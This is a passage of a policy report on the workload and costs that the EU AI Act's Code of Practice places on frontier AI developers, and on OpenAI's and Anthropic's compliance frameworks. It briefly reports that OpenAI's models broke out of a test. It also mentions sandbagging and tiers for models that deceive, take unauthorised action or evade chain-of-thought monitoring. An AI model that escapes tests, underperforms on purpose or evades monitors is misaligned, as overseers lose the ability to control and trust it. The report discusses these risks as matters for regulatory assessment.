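After testing, the developer compares each risk with the criteria it has set. It must leave a safety margin because the tests may have missed something, the safeguards may fail or the model may become more capable later. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back or restrict its release as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

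The developer makes this decision itself. The chapter does not require the AI Office's approval before release. The AI Office only has to receive the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market.

The report describes the model, its intended behaviour and its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). It gives a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It covers all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, how the testers obtained them, the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

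For each relevant evaluation, the provider attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. With 60 evaluations, that makes at least 300 samples. A script can collect them easily, but a single sample from a long task, in which a model writes and runs code for hours, may fill hundreds of pages.

The developer can reduce the amount of writing by referring to information it has already given to the AI Office and by covering several closely related models in one report. If publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, the developer also publishes a summary, from which it may remove trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

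The developer may also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must provide an interim report in the meantime. The interim report has to contain the detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, so the developer still needs to finish its tests and reach its decision before release. The delay mostly lets it complete the appendices after launch.

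### What has to wait for the finished model

Developers can do most of the work while the model is still training, including the Framework, the background research, the scenarios, the test design and the search for outside evaluators. Security has to be in place by then anyway, because someone could steal the parameters during training. Developers can also run quick automated tests, for example after each quarter of the planned training. These don't have to meet the full evaluation standard, and they can give early warning of a result that would stop the release.

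Before release, the developer has to finish the final evaluations, the tests of the safeguards, the risk estimates, the decision and at least the interim report. In the example, this takes just over five weeks, from 26 April to 1 June. If the developer would have spent three weeks on safety testing anyway, the rules delay the launch by about two weeks.

Good planning could shorten this further, because developers do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They could run the slowest tests on a nearly finished version and afterwards repeat only those whose results might have changed. The final stage might then take days if the last part of the training did not change the model much, but late training can add considerable abilities.

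A bad result can delay the release. If the developer in the example found an unacceptable risk at the end of May and needed another 20 business days to test new safeguards, it could not release the model before 29 June. For a company in a close race, this possible delay may matter more than all the paperwork. But the rules exist for such cases, and a developer that takes its own safety policy seriously would have delayed the release without them.

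### After release

The developer must keep monitoring how people use the model and what the model can do. To do so, it can collect user feedback, reward people who report flaws, or search public forums and known malware. If the developer sells its own products based on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

Besides the tests before release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It publishes criteria for choosing among applicants, and may not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Free access uses computing power, and someone has to review the applications and supervise the use of an unusually dangerous version of the model.

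A developer has to update the Model Report whenever the argument for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include a serious incident, a new testing method or a material change in the model's abilities. If the developer makes such a change, it has to complete the new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. Adjusting the tone of the model's answers would be unlikely to count, but giving the model control of a computer might. Companies that improve their models every few weeks therefore need a quick and reliable way to tell which changes require a new assessment and an updated report.

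The developer must also send an updated Model Report on its most capable models at least every six months. No update is required if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that replaces its flagship model every four months may never have to write a six-monthly update, but it will write three new Model Reports a year.

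Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines in the chapter. They depend on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

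The reporting period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Weekends seem to count, because these deadlines are set in "days" while others in the chapter are set in "business days". A developer that learned on a Friday evening that its model had helped to shut down a power grid would have until Sunday evening to report it. Meeting such a deadline requires staff on call, even in years without an incident.

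The first report can be short. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. That analysis requires suitable logs from before the incident, so the developer has to set up its record-keeping in advance.

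It is not always clear which events count as serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, but may not require one for future incidents.

### Relief for similar models and small companies

In August 2027, the developer in the example might release a smaller and cheaper version of its June model. It could then treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer", with the June model as the reference. To do so it must show three things:

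- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the June model on quick, relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that could make the risk materially greater.

The reference model must itself have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.

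If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to use outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It may also skip the public summary of the Model Report and, if the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A small model that specialises in programming might count as similarly safe with regard to biological weapons but not cyberattacks. It would then need outside testing only for cyberattacks.

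This helps companies that release families of models, because they can concentrate the heaviest work on the largest one. It is much less useful for the next flagship, which is supposed to be more capable than the last. Newcomers also gain little, because they have no earlier model and rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as a reference.

The developer can also lose this relief. If the June model turned out to be less safe than the developer had thought, the developer would have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped for the August model.

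Small and small mid-cap companies may also provide less detail in the Model Report to the extent that their size and capacity require, make one board member responsible for overseeing the risks instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. Their tests must still meet the same standard, so a small company with a frontier model has to find people who understand virology and cyberattacks, and it competes for them with companies that can pay far more.

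### Work without a fixed amount

The chapter sets precise deadlines but few precise quantities. It repeatedly uses the words "appropriate" and "state of the art" rather than specifying how many scenarios, tests, outside evaluators or employees are enough.

The chapter's glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Best practice is the method that providers of these models accept as the best available. State of the art means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A developer that does what all its competitors do may therefore fall short wherever the chapter calls for the state of the art. The standard also rises over time, so if one company invents a better test for sandbagging, others may eventually have to adopt it or show that theirs is as good.

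The effort should be proportionate to the risk. A developer may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule the risk out, or a cheaper method if the developer can show that it is at least as effective.

Vague wording can make the work lighter or heavier. A confident company may decide that two scenarios per risk are appropriate, while a cautious one writes twenty because it fears a fine. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still partly define compliance by their own criteria. They make important decisions, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. Signatories must record key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them, but the public may never see these records.

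The rules on responsibility inside the company are a good example of the problem. Under Commitment 8, signatories must allocate four roles:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company handles the risks, usually through a board committee.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks day to day, and falls to the executives who run research or products.
- **Support and monitoring** means checking and helping those executives, and falls to someone such as a chief risk officer.
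- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the system works, and falls to someone such as the head of internal audit.

A company that follows this governance model, as appropriate for its risks, can presume it has complied with the rule on responsibilities. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. A large corporation with an audit department and a risk committee may only need to change a few job descriptions. A young AI company whose founders make most decisions might have to hire two senior people and set up a new committee.

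It is unclear whether a company without an internal audit department must create one. The code of practice requires internal assurance but assigns duties to internal auditors only "if available", so the company could reasonably conclude that another team may do the job. It could also conclude that it needs a department, since the arrangement that brings the presumption of compliance includes an internal audit function "or equivalent". The code also requires outside assurance "as appropriate", and the company must give everyone assigned these duties "appropriate" resources, including staff, money and computing power.

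The European Commission published guidance on the question, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on 28 October, more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. It examines how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and identifies the allocation of the four roles as the part that most needs clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a list of priorities and a detailed checklist.

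The checklist should save work for companies that are only now setting up these roles. Companies that signed in 2025 had to choose a structure without it, so some may have hired people they did not need, and others may now have to reorganise.

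## Estimates of the cost in money and staff

Most of the cost figures people quote for the AI Act come from one study that the Commission paid for before proposing the law in April 2021. It estimated the cost of the rules for high-risk systems, as the rules for general-purpose models did not exist yet. People have since applied its results to the whole Act, and a later estimate for general-purpose models used some of them.

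### The 2021 study and the impact assessment

The Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They used the standard cost model, a common way of estimating the cost of regulation, for five planned requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They split each requirement into small activities, such as checking data or holding a meeting, took a standard time for each activity from German government tables, and multiplied the total time by an average wage of €32 an hour.

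One estimate put compliance for an average AI system at 343 hours of work a year, or about €11,000. Extra staff, security tests and purchased data raised the total to €29,277. This was 17% of the system's assumed value of €170,000.

The 17% figure is what this report calls a gross cost, because it applies to a company that does none of the required work already. The researchers expected existing good practice to cut the average cost by 36% by 2025, leaving an incremental cost of €18,629, or 11% of the system's value.

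Most experts at the researchers' own workshop thought the hourly wage of €32 was too low for people who work on AI. That wage amounts to €62,400 a year for a full-time employee.

The European Commission's impact assessment, the official analysis of the proposed law's costs and benefits, used the study's figures but arrived at a much lower cost per system. The Commission left out human oversight because that cost falls on the system's user. It also left out accuracy and robustness because a company following normal business practice would make sure its product works anyway. This left about €10,000, and a further deduction for existing practice lowered the estimate to €6,000–€7,000. An outside review of the documentation, where required, would add €3,000–€7,500.

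The largest cost in the study is the quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and changes its products. A company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get one product approved, then €71,400 a year to maintain the system. A company upgrading an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 up front.

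People still quote these figures five years later, but there is little evidence for them. They rest largely on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described the costs of getting a medical device approved. The researchers presented his estimates at their workshop, where six of the 11 people who responded considered them the most realistic.

The impact assessment included nothing for setting up a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, pointed out in a critique (2022) that start-ups would have to build one from scratch before they could enter the market. Both points are reasonable, since a manufacturer of medical scanners probably has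 a quality management system and a new company selling recruitment software probably doesn't.

### The dispute over €31 billion

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, July 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor described as a pro-industry US think tank.

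CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the researchers behind the Commission's study, objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main requirements covered only high-risk systems. It also said that Mueller had ignored the work that companies already did.

The study's upper projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion if the law covers every AI system in the EU and no company already does any of the required work. If 10% of systems are high-risk and the cost excludes work companies already do, as the researchers assumed, the total for those years is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments.

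Before CEPS published its objections, Mueller had said that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. The researchers' estimate of 10% was a guess, and the Commission used a range of 5% to 15%. Even at 15%, compliance would cost only about €3.6 billion, excluding the cost of conformity assessments.

CEPS was less convincing about another of the Center's figures, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. It called this too high and suggested that the Center had simply added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but the study also adds these costs together, giving €264,400 to €401,450 for the first year. The problem with the €400,000 figure is that it is the top of the range for a company starting with nothing. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also applied it to businesses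 that "deploy" a high-risk system, whereas the study's estimate was for companies that put one on the market.

### How the figures spread to the whole Act

Neither of the Commission's documents includes a cost estimate for the duties on general-purpose models. The closest thing to one is a warning in the study's cost chapter that companies building on pre-trained systems may find it hard to document the original training data.

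The 17% figure does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, because the study counted compliance hours per product and divided their cost by the price of a cheap product. For a model that cost €450 million, the same €29,277 would be less than 0.01%. Applying 17% to that model would give €77 million, for which the study offers no evidence.

People began quoting the 17% figure without its context almost immediately. In 2021, a headline from the legal information service DataGuidance put compliance with AI regulation at 17% of "total AI investment costs". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) wrote in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that bringing some "AI systems and models" into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act could add up to 17% to development costs. Their source for the 17% is CEPS's rebuttal, which explains why the figure doesn't fully apply even to most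 high-risk systems. One of their two sources for the €400,000 is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which predates the AI Act by seven years.

None of this undermines the main argument that companies have reasons to look for loopholes. But a reader who saw the numbers there would reasonably conclude that they applied to a language model.

Industry groups have produced newer figures. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a company with 50 workers and one high-risk product would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, and was arguing for looser rules on machinery and medical devices.

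The source for the lower figure is the Commission's 2021 study, which gives a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for a company of 50 people without a quality management system. The new range therefore starts at the top of the study's range. The study's figure also already includes the first year of maintenance. The €600,000 comes from a 2025 study by another industry body, the German AI Association, and matches the sum of €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 in operating costs. The operating costs are annual, so it is odd to count them as an initial cost and then add more annual costs on top.

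DIGITALEUROPE also estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is more than twice the €1.5 billion, including conformity assessments, that the Commission's study projected for 2025. Bonefeld-Dahl attributes the estimate to a DIGITALEUROPE briefing but doesn't explain the method.

The article mentions the model rules only once. Employees of a large car manufacturer were creating 300 small AI apps a week, and Bonefeld-Dahl warns that the Act could treat each app as a new generative AI model that needs its own documentation. This seems very unlikely, because an employee who makes an app to summarise repair manuals doesn't come near the Commission's one-third threshold for modifying a model.

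### Savings from the Digital Omnibus

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it published estimates of the savings. Simpler technical documentation and other relief for small and medium-sized companies, extended to small mid-caps, would save at least €225 million a year, as Eunews (2025) reported. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that total covers the whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity law. A further €150 billion a year would come from digital wallets for businesses, which are unrelated to the AI Act's duties.

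Very little of this concerns model providers. The simplified documentation is for high-risk systems, and the European Commission noted in its proposal that the duties for general-purpose models already applied. The package gives the AI Office a larger role in supervising some systems built on general-purpose models. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot built on it may therefore deal with fewer national authorities, but this reduces the burden of the rules for systems rather than the rules for models.

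The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the savings estimates, objecting that the Commission had relied heavily on discussions with industry and had not provided a robust impact assessment. The Commission was also trying to persuade legislators to accept the package, so it had a reason to present large savings, just as trade associations have a reason to present large costs.

### The Future Society's estimate for models

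In December 2023, while the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text, the non-profit The Future Society estimated what the rules would cost a model developer. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) called the costs "negligible" and advocated stricter rules, but it published nearly all its assumptions, so the estimate is easy to check.

It has three parts. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, they work out as follows:

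- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five people work for three months on top of the company's existing safety testing. Three are legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year. The other two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found, from a job advertisement at Anthropic.
- **External evaluation, €101,162.** One evaluation costs about €92,000: ten expert-days at $3,000 each, €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs, and a month's work by 1.5 of the developer's own staff. The Future Society then added 10% because it expected one model in ten to need a second evaluation.
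- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** This is €30,000 for documentation and €330,000 for a quality management system.

Larger models need more testing. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the internal evaluation by a third, and the chance of a second external evaluation rises to 90% at 10^26 operations. The results, in thousands of euros except for the last two rows, are:

| | 10^24 | 10^25 | GPT-4 | 10^26 |
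|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | 363 | 483 | 508 | 644 |
| External evaluation | 101 | 138 | 161 | 410 |
| Documentation and quality management | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Total compliance cost | 824 | 981 | 1,028 | 1,414 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €457 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The Future Society counts compliance as part of the investment, so dividing the figures in the first column gives a slightly higher share than 1.34%. The share falls quickly because the investment grows 33-fold from the first column to the last, while the cost of compliance less than doubles.

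### What the estimate gets wrong

The Future Society costed Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which would have applied to all "foundation models", an earlier term for much the same thing as general-purpose AI models. Under the final Act, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally falls below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer doesn't have to run the evaluations that make up more than half of the €824,000. Most of the work included in The Future Society's highest estimate, 1.34%, therefore no longer applies to that model.

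The final Act does not require model providers to have a quality management system either. The €330,000 estimate for one appears to be Cobbaert's medical device figure again, from the top of the 2021 study's range. It includes fees for outside auditors, which a model developer does not have to pay, and up to €30,000 for product documentation, which The Future Society then seems to add a second time. The €330,000 makes up 44% of the estimated cost for a model trained with 10^24 operations.

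The Future Society's estimate has no separate amount for cybersecurity, which Parliament's draft required. It also leaves out the cost of reporting serious incidents, updating the Model Report every six months and giving outside researchers free access after release, all of which signatories to the Code of Practice now commit to. The figures therefore cannot be an upper bound for the final rules, although The Future Society described them as one.

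The investment figures also charge the full price of reusable hardware to a single model. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, The Future Society assumed 25,000 processors at $12,500 each and added networking and other hardware. It argued that capital limits developers, and that a company has to buy the processors before it can train anything. That fairly describes how hard it is to enter the market, but OpenAI could use the same processors for other models afterwards.

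If the hardware lasts four years and GPT-4 used it for six months, one-eighth of the hardware cost counts towards GPT-4. The model's total cost then falls from €457 million to about €95 million, and the share spent on compliance rises from 0.22% to 1.1%, which is five times as large but still small.

The wage bill is the main distortion for smaller developers. The Future Society assumed a wage bill of about €41 million, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, for models of every size. That is two-thirds of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations. A start-up that trained such a model with a €5 million wage bill would have invested about €24 million, and the same compliance work would cost 3.4% of that.

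The Future Society also assumed that the large developers would continue their existing safety tests with or without the law, and counted only the additional work. If the developers would have cut back on testing without the law, the estimate is too low.

### An illustration for a frontier model under the Code

The same method can roughly estimate the cost under the final rules. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast, and covers the first year of one flagship model trained with 10^26 operations, whose provider has signed the Code. The salaries, evaluator fees and training costs come from The Future Society's 2023 figures, with salaries rounded to €425,000 for a researcher or engineer and €200,000 for a member of the legal or operations staff. The amounts of work are assumptions.

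In the low case, the developer already tests its models thoroughly, protects them well and has a published safety framework, so the estimate includes only the additional work. In the high case, a newcomer has to build nearly everything from scratch.

| Work in the first year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | 1 researcher: €0.43 million | 8 researchers: €3.40 million |
| Framework, Model Report and other documents | 1 researcher, 2 legal or operations staff: €0.83 million | 3 researchers, 6 legal or operations staff: €2.48 million |
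| Monitoring, incident reports and updates | 1 researcher: €0.43 million | 4 researchers, 2 legal or operations staff: €2.10 million |
| Security | 1 engineer: €0.43 million | 20 engineers: €8.50 million |
| Outside evaluators | 80 expert-days: €0.34 million | 400 expert-days: €1.22 million |
| Computing power for the tests | 0.1% of the training run: €0.25 million | 1% of the training run: €2.52 million |
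| **Total** | **6 FTEs, €2.7 million** | **43 FTEs, €20.2 million** |

The testing estimates are based on the Code's four compulsory risks and its example of 20 business days, about a month, for each set of evaluations. In the low case, a team of three spends one extra month on each risk, equivalent to one researcher working full-time for a year. In the high case, a team of six spends four months on each. One outside expert per risk works for 20 days in the low case and five do in the high case, with €30,000 per risk for the evaluators' other costs.

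Computing power is priced as a share of the training run, with one-eighth of the hardware charged to this model. The estimates in the other rows have a weaker basis. The Code doesn't specify whether a newcomer needs five security engineers or 50, and security makes up 42% of the high case. A developer would want much of that protection even without the Act, so an estimate of the Act's own effect could reasonably leave out most of the security cost.

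The estimates depend less on salaries than on these choices about quantity. If pay has doubled since 2023, the low case rises to €4.8 million and the high case to €36.7 million, both still far below the cost of training the model.

Under The Future Society's method, the model is an investment of €2 billion, and compliance costs 0.14% of that in the low case and 1.0% in the high case. With one-eighth of the hardware cost, the investment falls to €293 million and the shares rise to 0.9% and 6.9%. These percentages are less reliable than the amounts in euros because they depend on 2023 hardware prices and on OpenAI's wage bill from 2022, when the company was much smaller.

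A developer with several models would not pay the full amount for each one. If it released three flagships in a year, repeated the testing and outside evaluations for each, and used the same staff for everything else, the high case would come to €34.5 million for the company, or €11.5 million per model. A smaller model that counts as similarly safe would add less.

If a developer without a systemic-risk model needed a lawyer and an engineer for a month each to prepare the documentation form, the training summary and the copyright policy, their time would cost about €52,000 at the San Francisco salaries above. The Future Society puts those salaries at two to three times European ones, so a European company might pay €17,000 to €26,000. A developer that had lost track of its data sources could easily need longer.

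None of these estimates includes the cost of releasing a model later. The 2021 study describes delayed market entry as a major cost but gives no figure for it, and The Future Society did not count it either. The work plan earlier in this report for a signatory of the Code showed a delay of about two weeks. If a new model would earn its developer €10 million a week more than the one it replaces, a two-week delay would cost €20 million, about as much as all the work in the high case.

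## What developers have published and built to comply

How much the rules add to a frontier developer's costs depends on what the company was already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety policies before the Code of Practice existed, and each has written a document for the new AI laws. Most of the safety work in these documents was already in the earlier policies. The rules mainly add work on harmful manipulation, reports to the AI Office and public summaries of training data.

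### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to comply with both California and EU rules. The document is 20 pages long, or roughly 4,000 words. In California, it serves as the safety framework that the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish since January 2026. For the EU, it is only the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code calls for. The AI Office is entitled to the full version, so OpenAI wrote at least 20 pages.

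The document is separate from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, which dates from December 2023. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Keeping the two separate lets the company set experimental goals in the voluntary policy without turning them into commitments that a regulator might enforce.

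The document's wording suggests that OpenAI drew on three sources. The descriptions of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks follow the Code's almost word for word. Loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which is California's phrase. The upper risk tiers come from the Preparedness Framework. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI has used that threshold since April 2025. The drafters probably spent more time reconciling these sources than writing new material.

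OpenAI's new document covers harmful manipulation in less detail than the other three risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", gives no tiers for it, and doesn't estimate its probability or severity. It had removed persuasion from the risks it tracked in April 2025, three months before the final Code came out. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than testing before it. That is plausible, since the harm depends on how many accounts an operation runs and whom it reaches, but the Code requires both. Unless the full version contains more, OpenAI still has to do most of this work.

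Part of the work on loss of control is new too. OpenAI already had thresholds for models that speed up AI research, and it has now added tiers for deception and unauthorised action, which it says may change substantially. A Tier 2 model, for example, can reliably avoid detection even when someone monitors its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

OpenAI also had to decide who is responsible in Europe. The provider is its Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the document and present important ones to that board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The lawyers must review the document at least once every 12 months. If they find that the company has not followed the Code, it draws up a plan to fix the problem. Overseeing systemic risk is a new duty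 for the Irish directors, but reading reports and holding meetings costs little compared with testing a model.

Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. Its grounds for skipping an update largely match the Code's, but one is looser. OpenAI sees no need for an update if the model's capabilities have "not materially changed", whereas the Code also requires that the model's tendencies and the ways people can use it have stayed the same.

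OpenAI also promises less than the Code demands in other places. It says that it "may" consult outside experts, whereas signatories must normally have independent evaluators test a new flagship. It doesn't estimate when its models will reach higher tiers. OpenAI may still be doing everything it should, because the full version may be stricter and lawyers tend to avoid public promises that the law doesn't require. But these gaps mean that nobody can calculate OpenAI's workload from the public text.

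Much of that workload would exist without the EU. California's law also requires a framework, a report on each new frontier model and the reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI ties only a few things to Europe alone, mainly the updates to Model Reports, the plans to fix breaches and the Irish board's role. Harmful manipulation also belongs on that list, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Repealing the Act's model rules would therefore reduce OpenAI's work by less than the number of its EU obligations suggests.

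### Anthropic, Google and the others

Anthropic also has both a voluntary policy and a legal compliance document. It has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the framework would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that much of its content had evolved from practices the company had followed for years.

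The list of risks seems to have grown after that. In December 2025, Anthropic named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, also listed harmful manipulation. That addition stems from the Code, not from California's law. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for manipulation.

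Other duties add less work for Anthropic. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows five revisions between September 2023 and April 2026, so a yearly review adds little. The company also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, about as often as the Code requires updates to a Model Report. But Anthropic introduced these reports in the 2026 version of the policy, after it had signed the Code, so it is unclear whether it would have published them anyway.

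Most other large developers had frameworks by the time the Code was final. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Google DeepMind published its first version that month. Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025, when xAI also released a draft. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, dates xAI's finished framework to 20 August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's to 22 September, both within 11 weeks of the Code. Google DeepMind's update added harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI and Anthropic also took up.

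The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Code influenced these revisions, because a company that revises its policy about once a year will sometimes do so just after a new regulation appears. Mistral made the same promise in Seoul, but its training-data summaries are the clearest public sign of its compliance work.

The broadest evidence on earlier practice comes from Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched companies' documents for practices similar to each measure in the Code's third draft, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures.

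This is good evidence that most of the Code's requirements predate it, but weaker evidence about the burden of compliance. A company may write that it tests for biological risks without giving its testers 20 business days or an engineer, and the additional work is whatever it must do beyond its written policy to meet the Code's standard. Stelling and colleagues do not claim that the companies complied. They also compared the companies' documents with a draft of the Code, which divided the safety duties into 16 commitments, while the final version has ten.

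### Old, adapted and new practices

The table's middle column is a judgement based on what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. "Adapted" means the company already did something similar and changed it.

| Duty | Origin of the practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide safety framework | Adapted | Both companies had one in 2023 and later wrote a legal version |
| Tests for cyber and biological risks | Predates the Code | Both ran them under their own policies |
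| Assessment of loss of control | Adapted | OpenAI added exploratory tiers for deception |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Largely created for the Code | OpenAI had dropped the topic, and Anthropic added it later |
| Testing by outsiders | Predates the Code, probably in a looser form | Both already worked with outside testers, but the Code sets rules on access, time and independence |
| Protection of model parameters | Mostly predates the Code | Encryption, access controls and security audits are normal at both companies |
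| Model Report | Adapted | Both already published system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards |
| Six-monthly update of the report | Created for the Code at OpenAI, unclear at Anthropic | Anthropic's own reports follow a similar rhythm |
| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | Adapted | Response teams existed, but legal deadlines are new, and California has its own |
| Oversight by a European board | Created for the Code | OpenAI gave the task to its Irish subsidiary |
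| Respecting websites' opt-outs | Mostly predates the Code | Both companies' crawlers read robots.txt |
| Copyright complaints and requests for model documentation | Adapted | OpenAI set up a special form for both |
| Public summary of training data | Created for the Act | Earlier disclosures were a few sentences in a model card |

Some of the new items developers have built to comply are small. For example, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page directs customers who want model documentation and people with copyright complaints to the same online form. A web developer might build the form in a day. Answering the submissions could take much longer, but the page doesn't list how many OpenAI receives.

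Both companies describe their compliance as a continuation of earlier work. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, cites years of testing, system cards and outside experts. This is largely true, but it is also what a company would want regulators and customers to believe. Firms asking for lighter rules, by contrast, have an incentive to present everything as an extra burden.

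A practice that predates the Code may still be partly a response to regulation. The European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of large models in June 2023, before either OpenAI or Anthropic published its first framework. Companies that expect a law often start complying early, partly to influence its content. The Code's drafters could then borrow from company policies, which would explain some of the similarities that Stelling and colleagues found. If that happened here, some of the practices counted as old in the table are an early part of the Act's burden.

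The Code's burden also depends on which practices companies would have dropped without it. Anthropic supported California's law partly because it prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments once competition intensifies. OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023, dropped it in 2025 and now has to address it again under the Code. An estimate that used OpenAI's 2023 policy as the baseline would attribute none of that work to the Code, while one that used the 2025 policy would attribute all of it.

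### METR's free template

A new developer without a safety framework can start from a public-domain example written for an imaginary developer by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR based an early version on the Code's third draft and released it in English, French and Chinese. It released a version for the final Code on 13 August 2025, about a month after the Code's publication. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated that November, also covers California's law.

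Colours in the text show whether each passage comes from the Code's specific requirements for a framework, its general request for a description of the company's processes, California's law, or none of these. A lawyer can therefore see which passages the company may cut. METR also gives concrete examples where the Code is vague. For instance, it suggests quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles and before the company gives the model new tools.

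The template leaves the hardest decisions to the developer. A bracketed note marks where the developer should add its own justification for the chosen test points. In the August 2025 version, the section on harmful manipulation begins with a similar note, where the developer should define a measurable tier. METR had examples for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so the gap is in harmful manipulation, as it is for OpenAI. This suggests that the difficulty lies in the state of the research, which more compliance staff would not solve.

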